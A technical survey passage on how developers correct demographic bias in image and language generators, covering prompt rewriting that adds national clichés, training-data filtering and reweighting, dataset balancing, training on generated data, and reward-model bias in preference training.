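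*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on 20 open prompts, such as "ceo", 20 where gender is fixed, such as "pope", and 20 where ethnicity is fixed, such as "samurai", with 100 images per prompt. It combines them because a test with only historical prompts would give a high score to a system that never diversifies. The precision score falls when a system shows people who don't fit the prompt, and the recall score falls when it leaves out people who could appear.

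Most generators had high precision but low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall of the unmodified generators, but it was also the most likely to change traits that should have stayed fixed. The researchers tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering towards random genders and ethnicities regardless of the prompt lowered precision. They got the best precision and recall by asking a language model several times which traits suited the prompt, then adding the majority answer to the prompt.

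This agrees with OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, where variety and historical accuracy rose together. But Friedrich and colleagues used only 60 prompts, most of which have a clear answer. "A surgeon in the 1950s" is harder, because most surgeons then were men but some were women. Showing equal numbers of men and women would misrepresent the period, and leaving the prompt unchanged might remove the women entirely. The system would need the approximate share of each group at the time, and for many occupations and countries nobody has compiled those figures.

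### Stereotypes that rewriting adds

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Aleksandra Urman and colleagues, is the most thorough study of rewriting in commercial systems. In one of their examples, DALL·E 3 diversified the prompt "a family" as OpenAI intended, rewriting it to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. But when a prompt named a country, the rewriting often added clichés about that country.

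Urman and colleagues wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", without naming a place. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Using 15 languages and 31 combinations of language and place, they produced 8,960 prompts in total. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they submitted all of them to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the rewritten versions. They could only use systems that return the rewritten prompt. They had planned to include xAI's generator, but the company stopped returning that text around March 2026.

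#### Two scores

The contextual markedness score measures how much the meaning of the rewritten prompt changes when the user names a place. A language model converts the rewritten prompts with and without the place into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is one minus the similarity between the lists. A score of 0 means no change. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47.

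A high score can be appropriate, because a living room in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio. The concern is that the systems treat America as the nearest thing to a neutral setting. Translation may explain a little of the gap for GPT-Image, since the researchers translated about half of its rewritten prompts back into English. It can't explain the gap for the other two systems, which returned all of theirs in English.

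The cultural flattening score measures whether the system adds the same few local words whatever the subject. It is the average of two shares:

- the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place
- the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words

If 20% of the added words were distinctive and 90% of the prompts received one of the top ten words, the score would be 0.55. The highest score in the study was also 0.55, for GPT-Image's prompts about Finland in Swedish. For the Swiss and Nordic contexts, between 77% and 96% of the prompts received one of the top ten words.

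#### Snow, pyramids and sombreros

The table gives the five most distinctive words that each system added for three countries, with the US for comparison.

| Country | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
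| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

(A galabeya is a loose robe, koshary a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and a felucca a sailing boat. Papel picado is cut-paper decoration, and talavera is painted pottery.)

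Urman and colleagues read the lists and judged these words to be stereotypes, though they acknowledge that people from the countries might disagree. Many of the words are accurate, since Finland does have a lot of snow and pine trees, but the systems add them to scenes they have little to do with. GPT-Image placed a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. DALL·E 3 put the pyramids behind a person doing sports in Egypt, and it gave an Australian opposition politician the Sydney Opera House and a koala. The clichés also vary by system. For example, "sombrero" and "mariachi" are not among GPT-Image's ten most distinctive words for Mexico.

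#### A test of what causes the stereotypes

Urman and colleagues tested how much the rewriting itself changes the pictures, since an image model might draw pyramids for any prompt about Egypt. They used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts about four English-speaking contexts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions, keeping all other settings the same. A third model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions. The table shows the share of Flux's pictures whose description included a given word.

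| Place | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "jack", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | "kurta", a long shirt | 7.8% | 16.7% |

The image model and basic request were the same in both columns, so rewriting must have caused the differences. SDXL showed the same pattern, with "jack" rising from 1.8% to 17.9% for the UK. Markedness rose significantly for all four places with Flux and for all but India with SDXL. The model that described the pictures could have its own biases, but these would affect both sets. An informal check of 150 descriptions of the commercial systems' pictures found no invented cultural details.

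The test covers only the US, the UK, Australia and India, and only one rewriting system. It doesn't include Finland, Egypt or Mexico, where the added words were most striking. The researchers later ran a smaller test on Switzerland that separated the effect of rewriting from that of the prompt's language. Rewriting still changed the pictures when the language stayed the same, and it added items such as fondue and lederhosen. The finding is therefore more likely to hold outside English-speaking countries, though one more country isn't enough to show that it holds in all of them.

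A developer can probably fix these stereotypes more easily than those in the image model, because the rewritten prompts are text that people can read, count and correct. In some systems, changing the rewriter's instructions might be enough. Outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses the rewritten prompts.

### What the image model adds by itself

India is the exception in the controlled test. Even with the original prompts, the open image models added bindis (forehead marks), dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. Rewriting added other clichés, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Correcting the rewriter might make the marigolds rarer, but the bindis and dhotis would still appear because the image model associates them with India.

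Rewriting prompts can immediately change how often different groups of people appear in images, without any retraining and with little delay. Nizam and Davis report that their language model adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per new prompt. But a rewritten prompt controls only the details it specifies, and the image model fills in the rest. For example, the rewritten prompts for "a successful person" specified suits and office towers but left the person's demographics to the image model, and DALL·E 3 drew 20 young white men.

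Adding "female" or "Black" to those prompts would have changed who appeared but might have brought in other stereotypes. Park and colleagues found that naming one trait can make the others more skewed. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. OpenAI saw a related effect in DALL·E 3 with a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't give her ethnicity. Describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

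A developer could respond by specifying more traits, such as age, hair, clothes and setting. But each added word can have its own side effects and moves the prompt further from what the user asked for. Someone would also have to notice each association before writing an instruction against it. Changing the association itself requires changing the image model's weights, either through its training data or through further training.

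## Filtering and reweighting the training data

Correcting bias in the training data is attractive because it affects every prompt, including those nobody thought to test. Some evidence suggests that this should work. Girrbach and colleagues found a close link between gender shares in training images and in generated pictures. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) found that changing the mix of training captions significantly shifted the bias of the resulting image generator.

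Reducing a skew in the training data is hard because developers have to alter hundreds of millions of items, most without group labels, and can't tell whether a change worked until they train a model on the altered data. Pretraining filters, a common tool, usually judge items one at a time, as output filters do, so they keep every acceptable photograph of a male chief executive even if men are overrepresented. They aren't designed to reduce such a skew and can make it worse.

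### What OpenAI's filter did to "a ceo"

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Before training it, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from that collection. OpenAI describes building the filter in these steps:

1. Write a specification of the images to remove, and gather a few hundred examples that do and don't fit it.
2. Train a classifier, set its threshold so low that it catches nearly every violation, and have people label the images it flags. Most turn out to be harmless, so they teach the classifier to raise fewer false alarms.
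3. Train hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data to find the violations it tends to miss. Search the full collection for similar images, and have people label those as well.
4. Run the finished classifier on the whole dataset, again with a threshold that favours catching violations over keeping harmless images.

OpenAI's reason for the last choice was that a developer can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break the content policy.

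To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic material, but filtering also had a side effect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifier may also have been biased. To measure the effect across the whole dataset, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

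Those two figures are too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures by themselves. If women made up 20% of the CEOs in the data and the filter removed women and men at those rates, women's share would fall only to 18.6%. The filter may have removed far more of the images from which the model learned to draw businesswomen, or the model may have exaggerated a modest shift. The size of the change is also unknown, because OpenAI didn't publish counts for the CEO pictures.

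### Turning a classifier's odds into weights

OpenAI's repair was to reweight the data, making some training items count more than others. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, leaving one-third dogs and two-thirds cats, so a model trained on the remainder would probably draw too many cats. The developer can fix this by doubling the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for every picture of a dog. This has the same effect as showing the model each dog picture twice.

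Nobody can list every category that a real filter has thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find them. It drew images evenly from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had the classifier estimate which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image x is then

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

An image with a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With equal samples from both sets, these odds equal the frequency of such images before filtering divided by their frequency afterwards. Multiplying by the weight therefore restores the original frequency. For the cats and dogs, the calculation is:

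| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of "unfiltered" | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Share after weighting | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, as in the simpler version.

The method needs a fairly weak classifier. OpenAI worried that a powerful one might learn the exact rule that the filter used. If a filter keeps 37.5% of all images, each surviving image is 37.5% as frequent in the unfiltered set as in the filtered one. A perfect classifier would therefore give every surviving image the same weight, and the reweighting would change nothing. A weaker classifier can detect that pictures of dogs have become rarer without predicting whether the filter would keep a particular one. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small version of CLIP.

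After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. The changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared in captions shrank to about 1%, one an increase and the other a decrease. OpenAI calls the word count a proxy, but it is a useful check because the weights were computed only from the images, without using the captions.

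#### What the repair restored

Reweighting returned the model to its original bias. OpenAI reweighted the filtered data to match the unfiltered dataset, and the model trained on the unfiltered data already drew mostly male CEOs. The company says that fixing bias in the original data is a difficult "sociotechnical task" and does not cover it in its description of the work.

The same arithmetic would work with another target. To give men and women equal total weight in a set of CEO pictures that is 90% male, a developer would weight each picture of a woman by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each picture of a man by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Unlike filtering outputs, weighting adds work only once, during training. But the developer would need group labels and a target for each occupation, as with a filter that selects by group. OpenAI needed neither because it only had to compare two versions of its own dataset.

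Reweighting also can't replace pictures of a kind that the filter has removed entirely. If only a few survive, the model learns repeatedly from the same few people, along with their clothes, ages and surroundings. A large weight could plausibly also make the model copy training images, since it has a similar effect to duplicating them. In the same account, OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, and that all of those images had many near-duplicates in the data, but it doesn't report testing whether large weights cause the same problem.

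### A looser filter for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The company says it did so because the change left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who had been over-represented among the images that the sexual filter removed.

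This addresses the side effect earlier than reweighting does, since ordinary pictures of women that stay in the dataset don't have to be compensated for. But the generator probably also learns more about suggestive imagery, so output checks such as DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images have to catch more.

OpenAI published no comparison of DALL·E 3 with and without the looser filter, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Keeping more pictures of women in the data evidently didn't make DALL·E 3 draw women as often as men in every role, since it still drew mostly men for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor".

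### How text filters affect women

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight broad strategies for filtering training data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked websites and a preference for text that resembles Wikipedia. They also found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, described no strategy for removing harmful text.

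They then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives women's share of the remaining mentions, which was 21.5% before filtering.

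| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
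| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The first five filters look for harmful text, and each affected a group of women most. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase women's under-representation. The direction is consistent, but women's overall share changes by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Women were scarce in the data mainly because web pages mention them much less often than men.

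The last two filters select for quality and removed men at higher rates than women. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because these filters are poor at finding harmful text. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, kept 69% of the sentences that other filters flagged. But a model learns from the text that remains, regardless of why the rest was removed. A developer who combined a quality filter with a harm filter could end up with data that has a higher share of women than the raw web.

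Total counts don't show which women the filters remove. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, although this is not one of the most common occupations for women in the samples. For men, the occupations removed most often were similar to the most common ones. Developers may want to remove pornography, but the same filters also over-flag ordinary text about some groups, and counts of famous names don't measure how much of that text is lost.

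### Training matched models

To see what a model learns from filtered data, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data, which is expensive. Counting what the filter removes isn't enough. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment of this kind, measured unsafe images rather than bias, but it is still relevant to what developers can expect from a filter.

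The researchers trained one type of image generator on several versions of a dataset of about 8 million images, most of them made by other generators. The versions differed in their share of unsafe images. The researchers then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which asked for unsafe content.

| Unsafe share of the training data | Unsafe share of the outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
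| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering made unsafe outputs less common with no measurable loss of image quality, but a model trained on no flagged images still produced many unsafe ones. Images the filter missed don't explain this, because the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6% when the researchers removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remainder to the model's ability to combine safe elements into an unsafe picture.

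The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6% when mixed into about 8 million and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. If bias follows the same pattern, diluting a skewed set of images with better ones could work as well as deleting some of them, though the experiment didn't test that.

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data, so in this experiment filtering made a difference only when someone was trying to get forbidden images. The side effect in OpenAI's experiment appeared with the ordinary prompt "a ceo". A filter's benefits and side effects can therefore affect different users, and a developer who tests a filter only with hostile prompts will miss the side effects.

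Models generated more nudity and sexual images as the share of such images in the training data rose, but hateful and humiliating images showed no significant relationship with their share. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity and sexual images depend on specific things appearing in the training data, while hateful and humiliating images depend on how a scene combines things. Most stereotypes probably also depend on such combinations, which would make them harder to filter out.

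After the researchers trained the cleanest model further on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the models that had started with more unsafe data, but by a smaller margin.

### Balancing groups and associations

Balancing is meant to correct the skew in the original data. The developer removes or reweights items until the groups match a chosen target. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, on a billion image-caption pairs each. Some image generators use a CLIP model to interpret prompts.

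They separated two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and its target share. Association bias is the difference between how often something, such as an occupation, appears with one group and how often it appears with another. A dataset with 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women has no representation bias if the target is equal numbers. If 40 of the men and 4 of the women are pilots, the dataset has an association bias of 4% − 0.4% = 3.6 percentage points.

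The researchers balanced the data for both and switched between the balanced and original versions at different points in training. The two biases responded differently:

- Representation bias depended on the data that the model saw last. Balanced data in the final 10% of training was enough to reduce it sharply.
- Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

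A short final round of balanced training can therefore make a model equally likely to assume that someone is a man or a woman, and a short round on skewed data can presumably undo the correction. Changing what the model associates with each gender requires much longer training. Similarly, further training of the language model OLMo increased the number of women in its answers, but the most male-dominated jobs in those answers stayed the same.

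A model can also learn bias through indirect links. It may associate pilots with men even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and other pictures link machines with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had a language model suggest such linking concepts, including "computer" and "briefcase", and removed their links with gender too. This further reduced representation bias, but the association between gender and occupation was worse than with simple balancing, probably because the data couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once and the extra ones made the original harder to meet.

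Balancing also made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions, although a newer design and cleaner data seemed to offset that loss. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream".

#### Swapping the people in the pictures

Developers can balance a dataset only on attributes that someone has labelled. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dataset can show dogs, pizzas and couches each equally often with men and women, yet show all three together mostly with men. Gender can also correlate with features that nobody labels, such as the colours in a picture or the distance between a person and an object.

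Their solution is to keep the scene and replace the person:

1. Mask the person in a photograph.
2. Have an image generator fill the gap with a man, and separately with a woman, making 30 versions of each.
3. Score every version on how well it fits the description, whether the objects in the scene are unchanged and how close the colours are to the original.
4. Keep the best version for each gender.

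Every background then appears equally often with a man and a woman, so the background can't predict gender, even if nobody has labelled it. The third step is necessary because the generator's images contain stereotypes of their own, such as women in brighter clothes.

The researchers used the results to train models that list the objects in a picture. For one of these models, the table compares swapping with two ways of balancing real photographs, repeating some or dropping some. To measure the background's influence, they hid the person in each test picture and compared how often the model guessed each gender. An unbiased model would score 1. Leakage, ideally 0, measures how much more the model's lists of objects reveal about gender than the correct lists do.

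| Training data | Accuracy | Imbalance in gender guesses | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Some photographs repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Some photographs dropped | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Originals plus swapped versions | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Swapped versions only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training on the swapped pictures alone nearly removed the background's influence, with little loss of accuracy. Adding them to the originals worked less well, possibly because most of the real people in a mixed set may be of one gender and most of the generated people of the other, which would make signs of editing a clue to gender. Leakage stayed well above zero in every case.

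These models recognise or describe images, so the results don't show how well swapping would work for a generator. A generator would also learn from the artificial people, including any flaws in how they look. And swapping gives every scene equal numbers of each group, which suits a kitchen or an office but would falsify a photograph of a historical event.

### Training on generated data

The web now contains generated text and images, so they enter later training sets whether developers want them or not. If a model exaggerates a stereotype and the next model is trained on its outputs, the bias could grow with each new model. Experiments so far give this prediction mixed support.

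In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced 20% to 100% of the images in a dataset of 2.8 million with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. They trained models to match images with captions and to write captions, then measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Some biases rose as the share of generated pictures increased, and others fell.

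The researchers offer two explanations. The original photographs may already have had much the same biases as the generated ones, so replacing them changed little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often drew blurred or malformed faces, from which a model could learn less about who was in the picture. Poorly drawn faces should matter less now that generators draw them well, so the result may not hold for current images. The study also covered only one round of replacement.

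Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, writing about half of each text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

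To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked which of two related professions, such as nurse and physician, each person had. The gender gap summarises how much the model's success rate differed between men's and women's biographies in the same profession. The last two columns refer to the version that continued real openings. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

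| Round | Gap, continuing real openings | Gap, writing whole biographies | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 12.8 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In the first version, the gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4 while perplexity improved. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, in line with existing stereotypes. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of a failing model appear.

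The early rounds support this best, because the gap grew in round 1 while the MMLU score barely moved. By round 5 the score had dropped by a quarter, which any developer would notice. The improvement in perplexity is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict text it wrote itself.

In the second version, the gap rose until round 2 and then fell almost to where it began. The fall was hardly an improvement in fairness, since a model that guessed at random would have no gender gap. The model's accuracy at identifying professions dropped from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell to 24.6, about what random guessing would achieve on a four-option test.

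The researchers also tried starting each round from a fresh model, so that only the generated text carried over. The gap still grew from 13.2 to 17.9 in one version and 18.9 in the other. The text alone was therefore enough to increase the bias, though less steadily. These results come from one very small model and one kind of text, and larger models may respond differently.

Developers who buy or generate training text can search it for stereotypes before using it. However, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can acquire bias against a group from training text that never mentions the group.

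## Changing the model by further training or editing

A developer can also change a trained model without going back to its original data. Preference training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people like. Distribution-level fine-tuning trains the model until its outputs approach target shares, such as equal numbers of men and women. Editing and steering change the numbers inside the model that represent gender or ethnicity. These methods all require access to the model's weights or internal calculations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them unless the developer offers them as a service.

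### Preference training

Preference training usually works in these steps:

1. People see several outputs for the same prompt and choose the best one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, so that it can score new outputs.
3. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
4. A penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its original distribution. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty.

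Without the penalty, the generator could maximise its average score by producing a single top-scoring output every time. With it, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The best possible result is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(score of y / β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the result, so score − β × log(new / old) has the same value for every output. Rearranging this gives the formula. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

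For two kinds of output, A and B, the formula gives

new A / new B = (old A / old B) × exp((score of A − score of B) / β).

An output filter multiplies the original ratio between two groups by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Preference training multiplies it by a factor that depends on the gap between their reward scores and can become very large. For example, if a generator draws 60 men for every 40 women and the reward model scores each picture of a man 0.1 higher than each picture of a woman, preference training multiplies the 60-to-40 ratio by a factor that depends on that 0.1 gap.

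| β | Factor | Men to women after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 62 to 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 65 to 35 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 80 to 20 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 92 to 8 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.6 to 0.4 |

If pictures of men and women got equal scores, the factor would be 1 and the split would stay at 60 to 40 for any β. A neutral reward model therefore leaves an existing skew in place. To reach equal numbers at β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score pictures of women about 0.04 higher than pictures of men.

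Real scores also vary within each group. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a group whose scores vary more can gain share even if the two averages are equal. Real training may also not reach the ideal result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β pushes it towards fewer and fewer distinct outputs, because any gain in score outweighs the penalty for losing variety.

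#### Bias in the scores

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited the reward models that developers commonly use for image generation. They adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, in 100 small steps, to raise the score the reward model gave it. This shows which changes to a picture raise its score without retraining the generators.

In one test, they searched for noise that produced a person from a particular group, such as an Asian woman, in response to "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the reward model's score and checked who was in the picture. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that had shown non-White people now appeared to show White people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that had shown White people almost always still did.

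Raising the scores may have turned non-White people White partly because noise found by such a search is fragile, so that any disturbance returns the picture to the generator's usual White doctor. Fragility can't be the whole explanation, because non-White people were much more likely to stay non-White when the researchers lowered the scores instead. The labels also introduce error, since a CLIP model assigned them by comparing each picture with photographs of real people.

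Another reward model, PickScore, made pictures more sexual, especially those of women. The prompts described everyday activities such as eating a pizza, but the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore's developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user rankings in which auditors found hyper-sexualised images of women.

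Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest", so they don't simply associate White people with good qualities. For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the US. The exceptions all favored men, who also scored higher in many jobs where women are the majority. The pictures in a set sometimes differed in details such as earrings or background, which could account for some of the gaps.

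Reward models can also favour traits that few developers would think to balance. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited portraits one attribute at a time and found that scores rose with attractiveness, whatever the caption. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its instructions to annotators emphasised personal taste the least.

#### From biased scores to a biased generator

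In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator using several reward models, rather than adjusting the noise behind one picture. Their prompts described 42 activities and named the person's ethnicity but not gender, as in "an East Asian person is baking cookies". The middle column of the table shows how much higher each reward model scored men than women, in standard deviations of its own scores. The last column is calculated from the published gender scores.

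| Reward model used in training | Preference for men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case the videos shifted in the direction of the reward model's preference, but the size of the shift was harder to predict. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it changed the videos more than the reward model built to prefer women. One possible reason is that, in the formula, the shift depends on the raw gap in scores divided by β, and standardising the scores hides that gap.

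The last two reward models show that developers can use preference training to correct a skew. Cai and colleagues built each from 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders, always marking the picture of the same gender as better. They didn't try a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's male skew. By the formula, it would preserve the skew instead, but neither result would correct it. The correction requires gender labels, a target, and a measurement of the generator's existing bias, since a preference for women would worsen the skew of a generator that already drew mostly women.

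The correction was uneven across ethnic groups. With the reward model built to prefer women, men made up 55% of the East Asian people in the videos and 70% of the Black people. Better gender balance didn't bring ethnic variety either. After training with HPSv2.1, the chance that two videos showed people of different ethnic groups, when the prompt named none, fell from 14% to 10%. (Some of the paper's other ethnicity figures lie outside the range that its own formula allows, so this one may be unreliable too.)

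Training with HPSv2.0 increased the share of men in the videos but also made the videos more coherent, so ordinary quality checks could miss the skew. The person's apparent gender stayed the same from start to finish in 98% of the videos, up from 89% before the training.

### Fine-tuning towards target shares

A reward model that scores one picture at a time can give pictures of women higher scores than pictures of men but, like an output filter, it can't favor a balanced set. Distribution-level fine-tuning solves this by calculating the loss or reward over a batch of outputs for the same prompt. Khalifa and colleagues' biography-writing model was an early example for text.

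*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) introduced a version for image generators. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates which group each person belongs to. The method then reassigns people to groups so that the batch would match the target with the least total change, and trains the model to move each picture towards its assigned group. A second loss penalises pictures that differ too much from the original model's output for the same prompt.

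Newer methods use rewards. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, count the groups in a batch of N pictures and give each picture of group k a reward of

log((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ),

where Nₖ is the number of pictures of that group. In a batch with 14 men and 2 women, each picture of a man gets −1.9 and each picture of a woman gets +1.9. With 8 of each, every picture gets 0. The same picture of a man can therefore earn a penalty in one batch and a bonus in another. For traits with more than two groups, the researchers subtract the average so that a balanced batch still gives 0.

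They applied this to gender, age and race in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on 10,000 neutral prompts. Their overall fairness index, where 1 is best, rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The improvement carried over to prompts containing loaded words such as "professional" and "poor", where the model's near-worst diversity score rose from 0.37 to 0.56. Pictures matched their prompts slightly better, and a score for visual appeal fell only from 5.79 to 5.76. Ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of face pictures raised the fairness index only to 0.62 and lowered the appeal score to 5.34.

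#### Rewarding a set for covering every group

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a set of pictures for including a clear example of each group. A classifier scores every picture for every group, and the method adds up the highest score for each group. Adding a picture of a missing group therefore raises the reward much more than adding another picture of a group the set already covers.

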